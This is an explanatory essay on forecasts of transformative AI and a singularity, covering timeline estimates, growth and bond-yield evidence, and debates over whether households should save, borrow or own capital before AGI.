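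The dates changed much more in November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was therefore speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put the real world five months ahead of the story. This is a bigger effect than making programmers 1.7 times as productive. If programming were half the work, doubling its speed would raise total progress by only a third.

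The update gives a unanimous forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. It defines this roughly as the point when a company would rather have AI researchers and no human ones than the best human researchers and no AI. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish contributor, had given even odds of this happening before 2029. The update also gives a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

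The group supported its forecast with several calculations. Extrapolating recent progress in a straight line gives the summer of 2027, and extrapolating the uplift that programmers report gives mid-2028. The methods differ, but all rely on a short run of recent data, much of it from one company.

METR's estimate is also very uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration on a logarithmic scale, which reproduces the group's figure of 1.7, AI's contribution could be anywhere from 1.2 to 2.4. Even Kokotajlo's version of the group's model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of reaching 1.7 by November. The group was right to distrust the model after that, but could not yet say what was wrong with it.

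### Altman's "gentle singularity"

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, revived the word "singularity" in a June 2025 essay called *The Gentle Singularity*. It begins, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Vinge's followers had used "event horizon" to mean the limit of what anyone can predict, but Altman still made predictions. He thought 2026 would probably bring systems that could work out new insights, and 2027 might bring robots that could do tasks in the real world. He expected intelligence and energy to become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s.

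He meant that the process had begun and would feel gradual to those living through it. He wrote that an exponential curve looks vertical ahead and flat behind from any point on it. He described scientists who were already two or three times as productive with AI, and called the use of AI to speed up AI research a "larval" form of self-improvement. He also expected robots to build more robots and data centres to build more data centres.

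Altman acknowledged that whole classes of jobs would disappear. He expected the world to get richer so quickly that governments could consider policies they had never been able to afford. He also expected people to find new things to do, as they had after the Industrial Revolution. His forecast is closest to accelerating change, with an intelligence explosion slow enough for society to adjust. But the essay gives no calculation to support that speed, and Altman runs a company that sells AI.

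### Hassabis and Legg

*Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (Marcus, 2026) quotes an interview in which a journalist told Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that Altman considered the term AGI underdefined and wished everybody could agree that we had "whooshed by" it towards superintelligence. Hassabis answered "absolutely not" and said that AGI should not become a marketing term.

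Hassabis defines AGI as AI with all the cognitive abilities that people have, including those of the greatest scientists and artists, and in January 2026 he added physical skill. Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) describes one test he has proposed. Researchers would train an AI only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could work out general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915.

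Hassabis has nevertheless brought the midpoint of his forecast forward by about four years in ten months. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that he expected AGI in five to ten years in December 2025, around 2030 in May 2026, and in two to three years in October, or 2028 to 2029. In April he still listed continuous learning, memory and consistent reasoning as unsolved problems. He has also admitted that some of his urgent language was meant to make governments and economists pay attention. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accepts Hassabis's definition of AGI but rejects his date, writing that nobody will see AGI this decade.

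Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, has changed his date far less. Hassabis recalls Legg predicting in 2010 that AGI would take 20 years, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*. On his blog at the end of 2011, Legg gave 2025 as the most likely year and 2028 as the average of his range. On 25 November 2026 he put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, and provisionally at 65%, as Digg reported that month in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*.

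Legg defines "Minimal AGI" as an AI that can do the kinds of thinking people can typically do. A system could meet that definition and still fail Hassabis's Einstein test badly, so the two men's dates are closer than they look. Legg's definition is also more relevant to wages, since very few people are paid to make discoveries like general relativity. Kurzweil's date of 2029, unchanged since 1999, once looked extreme compared with other forecasts but now falls in the middle of them.

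### Those who expect slower effects

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published the most influential case for slower change, *AI as Normal Technology*, on the Knight First Amendment Institute's website in the same month as *AI 2027*. They counted electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so they were not predicting that AI would matter little. They argued that a new capability affects the economy only after companies have built products with it, people have learned to use them, and organisations have rearranged their work. Factories, for example, took about forty years to get the full benefit of electric motors, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and production lines.

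Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* on 10 November 2026, the same day that *AI 2027* moved its dates forward. They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but think that people and organisations will set the pace of its effects. In their view, many chief executives of AI companies and some of the industry's fiercest critics wrongly assume that superintelligence would overcome every obstacle.

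Medicine is their main example. AI may find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials would still take years. If a drug needs four years of discovery and eight years of trials, instant discovery only shortens the total from twelve years to eight. They want to know whether computer simulations could shorten the trials by replacing some of the testing, and how regulators would have to change. They are starting a research organisation to study such questions.

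Their argument applies least well to AI research itself. A company can give its own researchers a new model on the day it is ready, without a clinical trial or a regulator's permission. The three authors therefore treat automated AI research as something to test. They see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose answers are easy to check, where AI has improved rapidly, and open-ended tasks. In their first trial, AI agents wrote research papers, which expert reviewers clearly rejected.

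That result is compatible with METR's estimate, because AI could be doing most of the programming at Anthropic while people still decide what is worth trying. In that case, the work left to people limits how much research speeds up. If it is a fifth of the total, research can become at most five times as fast, even if AI does the rest instantly. To produce a year of progress every week, as in *AI 2027*, people's share could be no more than about 2%.

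## Do growth figures and markets show a singularity coming?

Advice to get rich from a singularity assumes that share prices do not already reflect the possibility of one. Suppose a share is worth $50 if AI disappoints and $200 if AI transforms the economy. If most investors see a 20% chance of transformation, the share costs about $80. A buyer who sees a 60% chance values it at $140 and expects to gain 75%. But if other investors agree with her, the share already costs $140, and she can expect only an ordinary return even if her estimate is right.

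Hanson's 1994 advice to own capital as insurance against falling wages is less affected by this problem, since people buy fire insurance without expecting to profit from it. But the same savings buy fewer shares at $140 than at $80, so they provide less protection once the share price reflects the forecast.

Economists have looked for signs of a singularity in growth statistics, which show what has happened so far, and in bond and share prices, which depend on what investors expect.

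### Nordhaus's six tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2021), a paper he began circulating in 2015, the Nobel-winning economist William Nordhaus examined whether ever cheaper computing could make economic growth keep speeding up.

The answer depends on how easily computers and other capital can replace labour, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If this elasticity is 2, a 1% fall in the cost of capital relative to wages leads firms to use about 2% more capital per worker, so capital takes a larger share of their spending. If it is 0.5, they use only about 0.5% more, and capital's share shrinks.

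A standard formula for output is

Y = [0.4K^((s − 1)/s) + 0.6L^((s − 1)/s)]^(s/(s − 1)),

where K is capital, counting improvements in its quality, L is labour and s is the elasticity. Start with K and L both equal to 1, so that capital earns 40% of income, then multiply capital by 100 and keep the same number of workers. If the elasticity is 2, output rises 21-fold and capital's share of income goes up to 87%. If it is 0.5, output rises by only two-thirds and capital's share falls below 1%. Even infinite capital would add almost nothing more, because production is now held up by the shortage of people. Only the first economy can have runaway growth.

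Nordhaus simulated an economy with a fixed workforce, an elasticity of 1.25 and capital that improves by 10% a year. Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* notes that growth in Nordhaus' model accelerates even though the rate of innovation never changes. Nordhaus compared six of the model's predictions with economic data.

| Prediction | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|
| Productivity growth speeds up | It was slowing |
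| Capital's share of income rises towards 100% | It was rising slowly |
| Capital goods get cheaper faster and faster | Outside computing, prices were falling slowly |
| Capital grows faster than output | It was growing slightly more slowly |
| Information technology becomes most of the capital stock | Its share was rising slowly |
| Wage growth speeds up | It was slowing |

By Overcoming Bias's count, four of the six predictions had the wrong sign. The shares of capital and of information technology were moving in the predicted direction, but would have taken about a century to reach the levels the model associates with a singularity. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum post about the paper, says the paper concluded that no singularity would occur before 2100.

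American productivity growth has since picked up. Output per hour in businesses outside farming grew by about 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019 and by about 2% a year from 2019 to 2025, though it had grown by almost 3% a year around the time of the internet boom. Workers' share of that output fell from about 63% in 2000 to about 54% in late 2025, the lowest since records began in 1947. That is a large loss for workers, but at the same pace it would take another 150 years for all of the output to go to capital. Average hourly pay rose by only about 1% after inflation in 2025. The result for information technology has probably changed most, because companies have spent heavily on data centres since 2023.

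The wage test can mislead households, because slow wage growth is evidence against Nordhaus's kind of singularity but not against Hanson's. Machines in Nordhaus's model replace workers imperfectly, so the remaining human work becomes more valuable. In the example with an elasticity of 2, wages rise 4.6-fold while output rises 21-fold. Hanson expected machines that could do a person's whole job for less, which would make wages fall.

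Growth figures also give little warning. Under the simple hyperbolic formula, which von Foerster's team used for population, the growth rate is one divided by the number of years left until the singularity. An economy growing by 2% a year would have 50 years left, and twenty years earlier it would have been growing by 1.4%. The recent rise in American productivity growth is about as large as that difference of 0.6 percentage points, but so are many ordinary fluctuations. An intelligence explosion that began inside a few AI laboratories might not affect national statistics until it was well under way.

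### How a singularity would affect interest rates

Investors can react to a forecast before it comes true, so bond prices might give an earlier warning. Miller predicted in 2008 that people who expected a singularity would save less, which would raise interest rates. In a January 2023 forum post, Chow and colleagues applied this reasoning in reverse, arguing that real interest rates were too low for investors to be expecting transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. They expanded the argument later that year in a working paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023).

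Consider a woman deciding whether to spend $100 now or lend it for a year. She is impatient, which makes money next year worth less to her by a fraction ρ. She also has a probability δ of dying before she can spend it. And if her spending grows by a fraction g, she will be richer next year, when an extra dollar will do less for her. How much less depends on σ, her willingness to shift spending from one year to another. If an extra dollar is worth C^(−1/σ) to her when she spends C a year, growth of g reduces its value by about g/σ. She will lend only if the interest makes up for all of this, so the real interest rate is roughly

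r = ρ + δ + g/σ.

With ρ at 1%, no risk of death and σ equal to 1, expected growth of 2% a year gives a real interest rate of 3%. Expected growth of 30% a year, a common definition of "explosive" growth, gives 31%. With 30% growth, the rate is 16% if σ is 2 and 61% if σ is 0.5. All three rates for 30% growth are far above the real yields in Chow and colleagues' data, which had never gone above 5%.

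Expecting a catastrophe increases δ, so it also raises the interest rate. If everyone saw a 50% chance of human extinction within a year and otherwise expected their incomes to stay the same, they would prefer to borrow at any rate below 100%.

This is why Chow and colleagues preferred interest rates to share prices. Extinction would make shares worthless, so high hopes and serious fears can cancel out in a share price. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish explained in *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines* that even good news about growth can lower share prices, because higher interest rates make future profits worth less today. If a share will pay a $1 dividend next year and ρ is 3%, raising expected growth from 2% to 4% in the usual formula moves the price from $50 to $100 if σ is 2, but from $20 to about $14 if σ is 0.5. Economists disagree about which value of σ is closer to the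 truth.

### The evidence from bonds

The best measure of real interest rates comes from inflation-linked bonds (called TIPS in the United States), whose payments rise with consumer prices. Chow and colleagues found that in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher yields on these bonds tended to precede faster growth over the next ten years or more. Using surveys of professional forecasters in 89 countries, they also found that one percentage point more expected growth went with a real interest rate about half a point higher on average. But changes in expected growth explained at most a tenth of the changes in rates. No country's forecasters expected growth near 30%, so applying the pattern to a singularity means extrapolating far beyond the data.

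Studies of individuals support the idea that people invest less in a future they don't expect to see. People in Malawi saved more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which usually kills by about 60, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies don't show that the effect is large enough to affect a whole country's interest rates.

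Chow and colleagues then calculated what the 30-year real interest rate would be if investors believed particular forecasts. They assumed that transformative AI had a 15% chance of killing everyone and would otherwise raise growth to 30% a year. Without transformative AI, their model gives a rate of 2.8%.

| Chance of transformative AI, as seen from 2023 | Addition to the 30-year real rate, in percentage points |
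|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 |
| 45% by 2043 | about 3 |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 |
| 50% by 2027 | 13 |

The 45% row roughly matches a 2022 forecast by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. The chance of extinction makes little difference to the model's rate, because people have little reason to save whether AI turns out to be safe or kills everyone. With Cotra's dates, the rate is 5.8% if AI is certain to be safe and 6.3% if it is certain to kill everyone.

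At the end of 2022, 10-year and 30-year TIPS both yielded 1.6%. In December 2025, the 10-year yielded about 1.9% and the 30-year about 2.6%. At 2.6%, $10,000 grows to about $21,600 in 30 years, after inflation.

The 30-year yield therefore rose by about one percentage point in three years, roughly what the table gives for a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043. But heavy government borrowing could explain the rise just as well. Chow and colleagues thought that inflation, the war in Ukraine and central bank policy were much more likely causes of a two-point rise during 2022. The AI Futures Project's forecast for automated white-collar work is closer to the table's last row, which gives 13 extra points, and yields had risen by nowhere near that much. In March 2026, one of the three economists was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations had not yet shown up in interest rates,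 according to the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026).

### Why yields might stay low anyway

Chow and colleagues saw two possible explanations. Either investors were right that transformative AI was not close, or they were badly wrong and anyone who knew better could profit. The researchers estimated that if long-term rates rose by three percentage points, holders of US government bonds would lose about $1 trillion, and people who had bet against the bonds would gain.

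A reader of their post replied that a price can reflect only what traders have thought about, and that hardly any bond traders had considered how likely transformative AI was. Someone pointed out that many people at the trading firm Jane Street read LessWrong, where such forecasts are popular. Another reader answered that Jane Street doesn't make bets on interest rates that take years to pay off. Chow and colleagues gave an example of traders working out a secret. After the United States tested hydrogen bombs in 1954, the economist Armen Alchian noticed that shares in lithium producers had jumped by 461%, and correctly concluded that the bomb used lithium. But that bet paid off quickly, while money was still useful.

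Ignorance is a weaker explanation now than it was in 2023, because investors talk about AI constantly. The cost of the bet is a more lasting problem. Chow and colleagues suggested betting against a fund of long-term TIPS, which they estimated would lose 60% of its value if rates rose by three percentage points. That estimate uses a rule of thumb that works for small rate changes. For a single payment due in 20 years, the exact loss is about 44%, which would still be a large gain for anyone who had bet against it.

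An investor who bets on a singularity in 2030 profits only if other investors come to agree with her well before then. If they agree only in the final month, her profit comes when she is about to die or no longer needs money. In the meantime, the price could move against her and force her to give up the bet. She could instead save less and spend more, but one person's spending has no visible effect on interest rates. A reader of the appendix on share prices added that fund managers are paid to pick investments, not to tell clients to withdraw their money and spend it.

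Low yields are also compatible with a singularity that benefits only some people. Suppose a bond buyer sees even odds that in 20 years her income will be ten times what it is today or half of it. Her average expected income is then just over five times today's. If she were certain of getting that average, with ρ at 1% and σ equal to 1, she would want about 9% a year to lend. But she is uncertain, and an extra dollar would be worth a tenth as much to her as it is today in the good case and twice as much in the bad one. On average, a dollar in 20 years is worth slightly more to her than a dollar today, so she will lend for less than 1% a year.

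Chow and colleagues had replied that wealthy investors' preferences have the most influence on asset prices, and that 30% growth could not happen without benefiting everyone. The economist Caleb Maresca disputed this with a model in which the gains go to people who own risky assets such as shares, while other people set the price of safe bonds. In his results, summarised in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% a year, but the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. The extra return that shares pay over safe bonds rises from 6% to more than 20%.

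A year earlier, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) had reached the opposite result. In its model, a household's wealth when transformative AI arrives determines how much AI labour it controls. This gives people an additional reason to build up wealth, yet interest rates rise well before the AI arrives. The direction of the effect on interest rates therefore depends on who will own the machines and who is lending, which nobody knows yet.

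The kind of growth matters too. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objected that economic growth "is not really one thing". Chow and colleagues' working paper cites Philip Trammell's point that new products can keep money valuable to people who are already rich. Someone who expects to own ten cars has little reason to save for an eleventh, but would have good reason to save for a treatment they expect in 2045 that adds twenty healthy years.

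These exceptions apply only to a boom, because extinction leaves no owners and no new products. Low yields are therefore better evidence that investors don't expect AI to kill them soon than that they don't expect rapid growth, although a correct bet on extinction would also be the hardest to collect.

### Bond yields around new AI models

The level of interest rates depends on many things besides AI. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) instead looked at how yields changed around major AI model releases. The first version of the paper covered 15 release dates from five companies, according to MIT Sloan. The July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025, for models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

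Long-term yields fell by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and were still lower six weeks after the release. A lower yield means a higher bond price, although MIT Sloan's article reports that prices fell. A bond that pays $100 in 20 years costs $45.64 at a yield of 4% and $46.53 at 3.9%, so the holder gains about 2%.

To test whether this could be chance, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation with 5,000 sets of random dates, each with the same number of dates per year as the real set. After correcting for testing many bonds at once, they found that random dates would produce changes as extreme as the real ones about 4% of the time, measured from 15 trading days before a release to 15 after. With 30 days on each side, the figure was 13%, too high to rule out chance.

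Separating good news about AI progress from bad made the pattern clearer. The measure was the median forecast on the Metaculus question about general AI, the one that requires a system to assemble a model Ferrari. The forecast moved earlier for 17 of the releases, which counted as good news, and later for 13, which counted as bad. Yields fell significantly only around the good-news releases. A result so extreme would arise by chance less than 1% of the time in the shorter window and 4% of the time in the longer one. The result held when any single release was left out, and when controls were added for economic surprises, stock market volatility and the tone of the news.

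Thirty releases are a small sample, and 16 of them came in 2025, so the periods around them overlap heavily. Also, if each release had permanently lowered yields by 0.1 percentage points, all thirty would have lowered them by three points. Instead, the yield on ordinary 10-year government bonds rose from about 3.7% when ChatGPT came out to about 4.2% at the end of 2025. Either other forces pushed yields up by more than three points, or most of the declines faded after the six weeks that the study followed.

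The fall in yields is puzzling because, by the simple formula, lower yields mean that investors expect less growth or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited plenty. Andrews and Farboodi calculated that to explain the fall, the average release would have had to cut expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. Over thirty releases, the first figure adds up to almost 1.5 points a year, which is most of normal growth. It is hard to believe that investors became so much more pessimistic about growth because AI was improving faster than forecasters had expected.

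One explanation, from Maresca's model, is that investors who fear for their wages might buy bonds when AI advances. Another is that AI makes rich people richer, and they save much of the gain. A third is that faster growth would bring in more tax and make government debt safer. Andrews and Farboodi found little support for the third explanation, because the price of insurance against an American government default didn't change consistently around the releases. They could not decide between the other two.

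Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, built on an early version of the study and found that yields fell around releases of closed models, which their makers offer only as a service, but rose around releases of open models, which anyone can download. This fits Maresca's argument if investors think open models spread the gains more widely, though Björkegren doesn't show that investors had this in mind.

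Some professional investors have taken the results seriously. *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?*, from PIMCO, one of the world's largest bond managers, concludes that AI may lower real interest rates over the medium term even if it raises growth in the long run. That would help people who already own long-term bonds and hurt anyone who followed the 2023 suggestion to bet against them.

Andrews and Farboodi found no clear movement around the releases in the S&P 500, or even in the shares of Nvidia, whose chips several of the AI companies use. Bond yields did fall, but households could not easily have profited from this, because the fall began two or three weeks before the releases, when outsiders often did not know that a new model was coming.

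## Own more capital, or stop saving? Advice from 2023 to 2026

Households got no clear warning from bond and share prices, so recent financial advice mostly relies on arguments about what money will buy once machines do most of the work. Some advisers repeat Hanson's 1994 advice to own as much capital as possible before wages disappear. Others say saving for a distant retirement matters much less than it used to, or not at all.

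### When money can buy talent

*By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, by the blogger L Rudolf L (2024), argued that money will matter more after AGI, contrary to the common belief that it will stop mattering. Today, people with money can easily buy a factory but have trouble hiring talent, because good people are rare and hard to recognise, and the best often care more about their own projects than about pay. Jeff Bezos, for example, started the rocket company Blue Origin two years before Elon Musk started SpaceX and funded it better for most of its history, yet SpaceX became far more successful.

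AI that can replace human workers would change this. Once a company has an AI that does research well, it can run as many copies as it can pay for. Investors who now have to find a gifted founder could instead start hundreds of companies run by AIs. Money would then achieve more than it does now, but people without it would have nothing to sell, because AI could do their work.

Rudolf expected workers to lose political influence along with their wages. Since the Industrial Revolution, governments have had a selfish reason to educate people and let them prosper, because skilled workers make a country richer and stronger. If machines ran the economy and the army, that reason would disappear. He doubted that politicians would reduce wealth inequality afterwards, since large falls in inequality have come from total war, revolution, state collapse and plague. His best case was a society like a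 richer, more unequal Norway, where everybody lives well but hardly anyone can rise through their own work.

Many readers took the essay as advice to save money. In a note he added later, Rudolf complained that they had read "capital" as only money, when he also meant things like factories and data centres. He wrote that his main point was about society losing its reasons to care about people. One of his calculations makes personal savings look unnecessary. If American billionaires gave away 1% of their wealth, that wealth would have to double 16 times before the gift was worth $500,000 for every person on Earth, which would take four years if it doubled every three months.

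Someone who receives $500,000 from strangers doesn't need much of a pension. She might still want capital for influence, but an ordinary household's savings will not buy much influence in a world of trillionaires. Rudolf accepted that his argument made personal finance more important over the next two to ten years, but said he would be sad if it persuaded anyone to take a job in quantitative finance. He wanted his readers to try to change the world, because he thought these might be the last years in which ambitious people without money could do so.

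### Todd on savings, debt and citizenship

In the same month, Benjamin Todd, who used to run the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, published more practical advice in *How can an ordinary person prepare for AGI?* (Todd, 2024). He recommended building up large savings before wages collapse and choosing investments that would do well in an AI boom. He also suggested taking on long-term debt at a fixed interest rate and getting citizenship of a country likely to control much of the wealth from AI, such as the United States or a close ally.

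Todd defended the advice in a podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *How to Prepare for AGI (with Benjamin Todd)* (2025). The host raised the objection that a person's choices will make no difference if the world changes completely. Todd answered that people should plan for the outcomes in which their choices do matter, unless they are something like 99% sure that their choices won't. He said that spending 20% more each year for five years might get him an extra holiday, but if he spent all his savings and AGI didn't come, he would have no pension.

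Todd also referred to Merton's portfolio problem, a standard model of how much to spend and how much to invest. He said that even with a fairly large allowance for the chance that money stops being useful, people should spend only 1 or 2% more under this model. This probably means 1 or 2% of a person's wealth each year, which can be a large increase in spending. In a simple version of the model, a woman lives off her investments, and each doubling of her spending does her the same amount of good. If money has a 2% chance each year of becoming useless, she should spend an extra 2% of her wealth each year. With $1 million, she might go from spending $30,000 a year to $50,000, an increase of two-thirds.

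A 2% yearly chance also adds up to only 18% over ten years. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that money will become useless within ten years is assuming a yearly chance of about 7%. Under the same model, she would still not spend everything at once, but would spend about $100,000 a year.

Todd's other main reason for saving was that returns could be enormous. The world would need huge numbers of chips, robots and factories, so capital would be scarce for a while. He thought savings might grow a hundredfold or more, which would take 94 years at 5% a year. He also expected money to buy things that are not yet for sale, especially extra years of healthy life. Some existing things, such as land, would stay scarce. The price of farmland might depend on how much sunlight it gets and whether anyone could build robot factories there. A home beside the Seine would be a luxury.

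Fixed-rate debt pays off if interest rates rise, as Miller had expected. A person who borrows $300,000 at 5% and can later earn 10% on a safe deposit makes $15,000 a year from the difference. But she could lose her job first, and falling prices would make the debt harder to repay. If prices and wages both halved, a mortgage payment of $1,500 a month would take twice the share of her pay. Yields fell around the release of new AI models, so a borrower who is right about AI could still be wrong about interest rates for years.

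The advice on citizenship depends on the government sharing wealth with its citizens. Todd estimated that American taxes take about 30% of output, and much of that revenue goes to welfare programmes. If those programmes merely continued while the economy grew very quickly, American citizens could be well off without owning anything. He also expected voters to demand a share if wages fell while a few technology executives became trillionaires. However, he thought an immigrant might need five to seven years to qualify for citizenship if everything went well, and he had not moved to the United States himself because the personal sacrifice was too great.

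If a country pays its citizens generously, they need less savings. The two parts of Todd's advice are therefore partly substitutes, and people who already have citizenship in such a country can save less than those who don't.

### Trammell and Patel on inherited wealth

In December 2025, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made the fullest economic case for owning capital. Their *Capital in the 22nd Century* started from Thomas Piketty's claim that, without strong redistribution, the rich pull further ahead because they save more and earn higher returns. They thought Piketty was wrong about the past. A worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so as the rich accumulated capital, its return fell and wages rose.

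Once robots can use the hammers, this correction stops. Capital remains useful no matter how much of it there is, and nearly all income goes to its owners. Small differences in saving then build up over time. Suppose two families each have $1 million and no other income, and capital earns 20% a year. One family reinvests 90% of its income and the other reinvests half, so their fortunes grow by 18% and 10% a year. After 50 years, the first family is 33 times as rich as the second.

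Share ownership is even more unequal than wealth as a whole. According to Trammell and Patel, the richest 1% of American households own 54% of publicly traded shares, and the bottom half own 1%. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own.

Poorer families often hold their wealth in a house, which Trammell and Patel considered almost uniquely unsuited to an automated economy. A cheap house near Kansas City doesn't help anyone make robots, and the very rich won't want it. Most of its value comes from an ageing building and from being close to other people, not from the land. The median American house costs about as much as 400 acres of Montana pasture. But a family that owns its home has somewhere to live and doesn't have to pay rent out of wages that might disappear, so the argument is more persuasive against buying a second house than for selling the family home.

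They expected shares overall to pay larger dividends, and young private companies built around AI to do even better. The general public mostly can't invest in such companies. Private firms held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold about 19% now.

They advised people to accumulate capital early, join or start private AI companies, and take unusually large risks: "you will probably go bust, but it is your only hope of catching up." They also recommended keeping the capital easy to move in case one country taxes it heavily. Anyone who reaches the top, they said, should save almost everything and switch to a strategy that balances growth against the risk of ruin.

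A simple bet shows why the advice changes at the top. Suppose a gambler has a 60% chance of doubling her stake and a 40% chance of losing it. If she bets everything every time, her average winnings are high, but her chance of having any money left after ten rounds is 0.6%. Under the Kelly rule, which makes wealth grow as fast as possible over a long series of bets, she would bet 20% of her money each time. This keeps her from going broke, but she won't catch up with somebody who started a thousand times richer and follows the same rule.

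Trammell and Patel said this advice was for people who want a noticeable share of the world's future wealth, for themselves or for a cause. The plan will probably bankrupt a household that follows it, so it does not suit one that wants to be able to pay for food and heating. The parts useful to that household are starting early and owning a broad fund of shares instead of relying on a house.

They also gave no date. A footnote cites the AI researchers' forecast for automating every occupation, with a midpoint after 2100, and a note from January 2026 adds that absolute wages might even be very high under what they call full automation. In the economy they describe, production no longer requires work, but people might still be able to earn a living from it.

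### Would the owners keep their gains?

Trammell and Patel wanted governments to tax large fortunes heavily. They thought this would be politically easier in an automated democracy, because the state would no longer need to let people keep their earnings as an incentive to work. But capital can leave a country that raises taxes on it. If an investor has equal amounts in two countries and one raises its tax, she can put all her new investment into the other. She would have twice as much in the lower-tax country after about a decade with a 5% return, or in less than a year with a 100% return. A tax high enough to limit inequality would therefore need worldwide agreement.

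The possibility of such a tax is a weak reason for an ordinary family to avoid owning shares. A progressive tax would take most from the largest fortunes, so a family with $200,000 would probably receive more than it paid. If governments fail to agree on the tax, the family will need its savings. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, warn that without such a tax, people with few savings during the transition might be unable to support themselves.

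Ioana Marinescu, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, worries that people who have done well out of AI will ask afterwards why they should pay for everyone else's problems (Rogelberg, 2026, *Despite his new trillionaire status, Elon Musk says money 'will stop being relevant'*). She noted that nobody yet knows exactly who will win and who will lose. That makes an agreement easier to reach now, for the same reason that people buy insurance before a fire. Altman used to favour a basic income, but Rogelberg reports that he now prefers "collective ownership", which would give people some of the capital itself.

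Owners could also lose their property. A LessWrong post, *How much of their original capital did the French nobility retain at the end of the French revolution?*, accepts that capital will probably matter more after AGI but asks whether today's owners will still have it. Revolutionaries took the nobles' property by force. The greater concern in the post is a quieter version, in which a few nobles make the law so complicated and full of loopholes that the others lose everything by due process.

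One commenter on Trammell and Patel's essay expected AIs to become the new owners of capital. The commenter argued that rapid change would create forms of capital that index funds are slow to include, and that AIs would know much more than people about which ones to buy. The human share of capital would then fall to roughly zero even if nobody broke a law. Critics of Rudolf's essay objected more mildly that value would move to whatever was still scarce for machines, and that today's rich might not own it.

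None of these objections includes a safer place to put the money. If owners lose their capital without compensation, saving will not have helped them, so that possibility, like extinction or abundance, is a reason to spend more now.

### Would people still pay for human work?

The case for owning capital is much weaker if wages hold up. An essay from Epoch AI guesses that human wages have about a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. Its author expects land and energy to limit production in the long run, because investment cannot create more of them. The 20-year risk is serious, but a 30-year-old would still have a two in three chance of being able to live on her wages at 50. The essay adds that people could live well on dividends, welfare payments or charity even if wages collapsed.

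In a talk on life after AGI, Cowen rejected the prediction of mass unemployment. He argued that many jobs will still require humans and that people will have more leisure overall. He also cited comparative advantage, the principle that it can be worth leaving some work to people, even if a machine could do it better, so that the machine can be used for something more valuable. That principle shows that people will have work, but not that the work will pay well, because a cheap machine still limits what an employer will pay.

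Human wages could rise a lot if customers insist on being served by a person. Suppose a family spends $50,000 a year on goods and $10,000 on care and haircuts, and machines then cut the cost of the goods to $500. If its income stays the same, the family has $59,500 left to spend on people's time. Other families are in the same position and the number of carers is limited, so carers' wages go up. Trammell and Patel accepted this logic and wrote that workers' share of income could even increase if human labour remains a bottleneck for some important goods and services.

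The disagreement is therefore about whether care or a haircut from a machine will be a close enough substitute for the same service from a person. Economists haven't settled this. In June 2026, Patel began an interview with Trammell and Alex Imas, Google DeepMind's director of AGI economics, by asking whether capital's share of income would increase at all.

### Musk's advice

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant*, quotes Musk telling Peter Diamandis, host of the podcast *Moonshots*, in January: "Don't worry about squirreling money away for retirement in 10 or 20 years." Musk expected AI to surpass the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030. He said that within five years people, even those without savings, would get better medical care than anyone can buy now, and that eventually everybody would have an income that let them have whatever they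 wanted.

People save for old age mainly to pay for housing, food and care when they can no longer work. If robots supplied all of these at almost no cost, or if the state supplied them, people would have little need for a pension. In that case it would be a mistake to give up time with young children to earn money for a retirement that would be comfortable anyway.

*Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI*, by John-Clark Levin, gives a more careful version of the argument. Levin observes that people eventually have enough of most things. Once everyone has replaced every toilet in the house with a smart toilet, for example, another price cut won't sell many more. As goods become abundant, people run out of time to enjoy them before they run out of money, as billionaires already do. A typical person would then need less money. Levin also expects governments to adopt policies that limit what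 capital can do, and notes that most people prefer a certain pleasure now to an uncertain one later.

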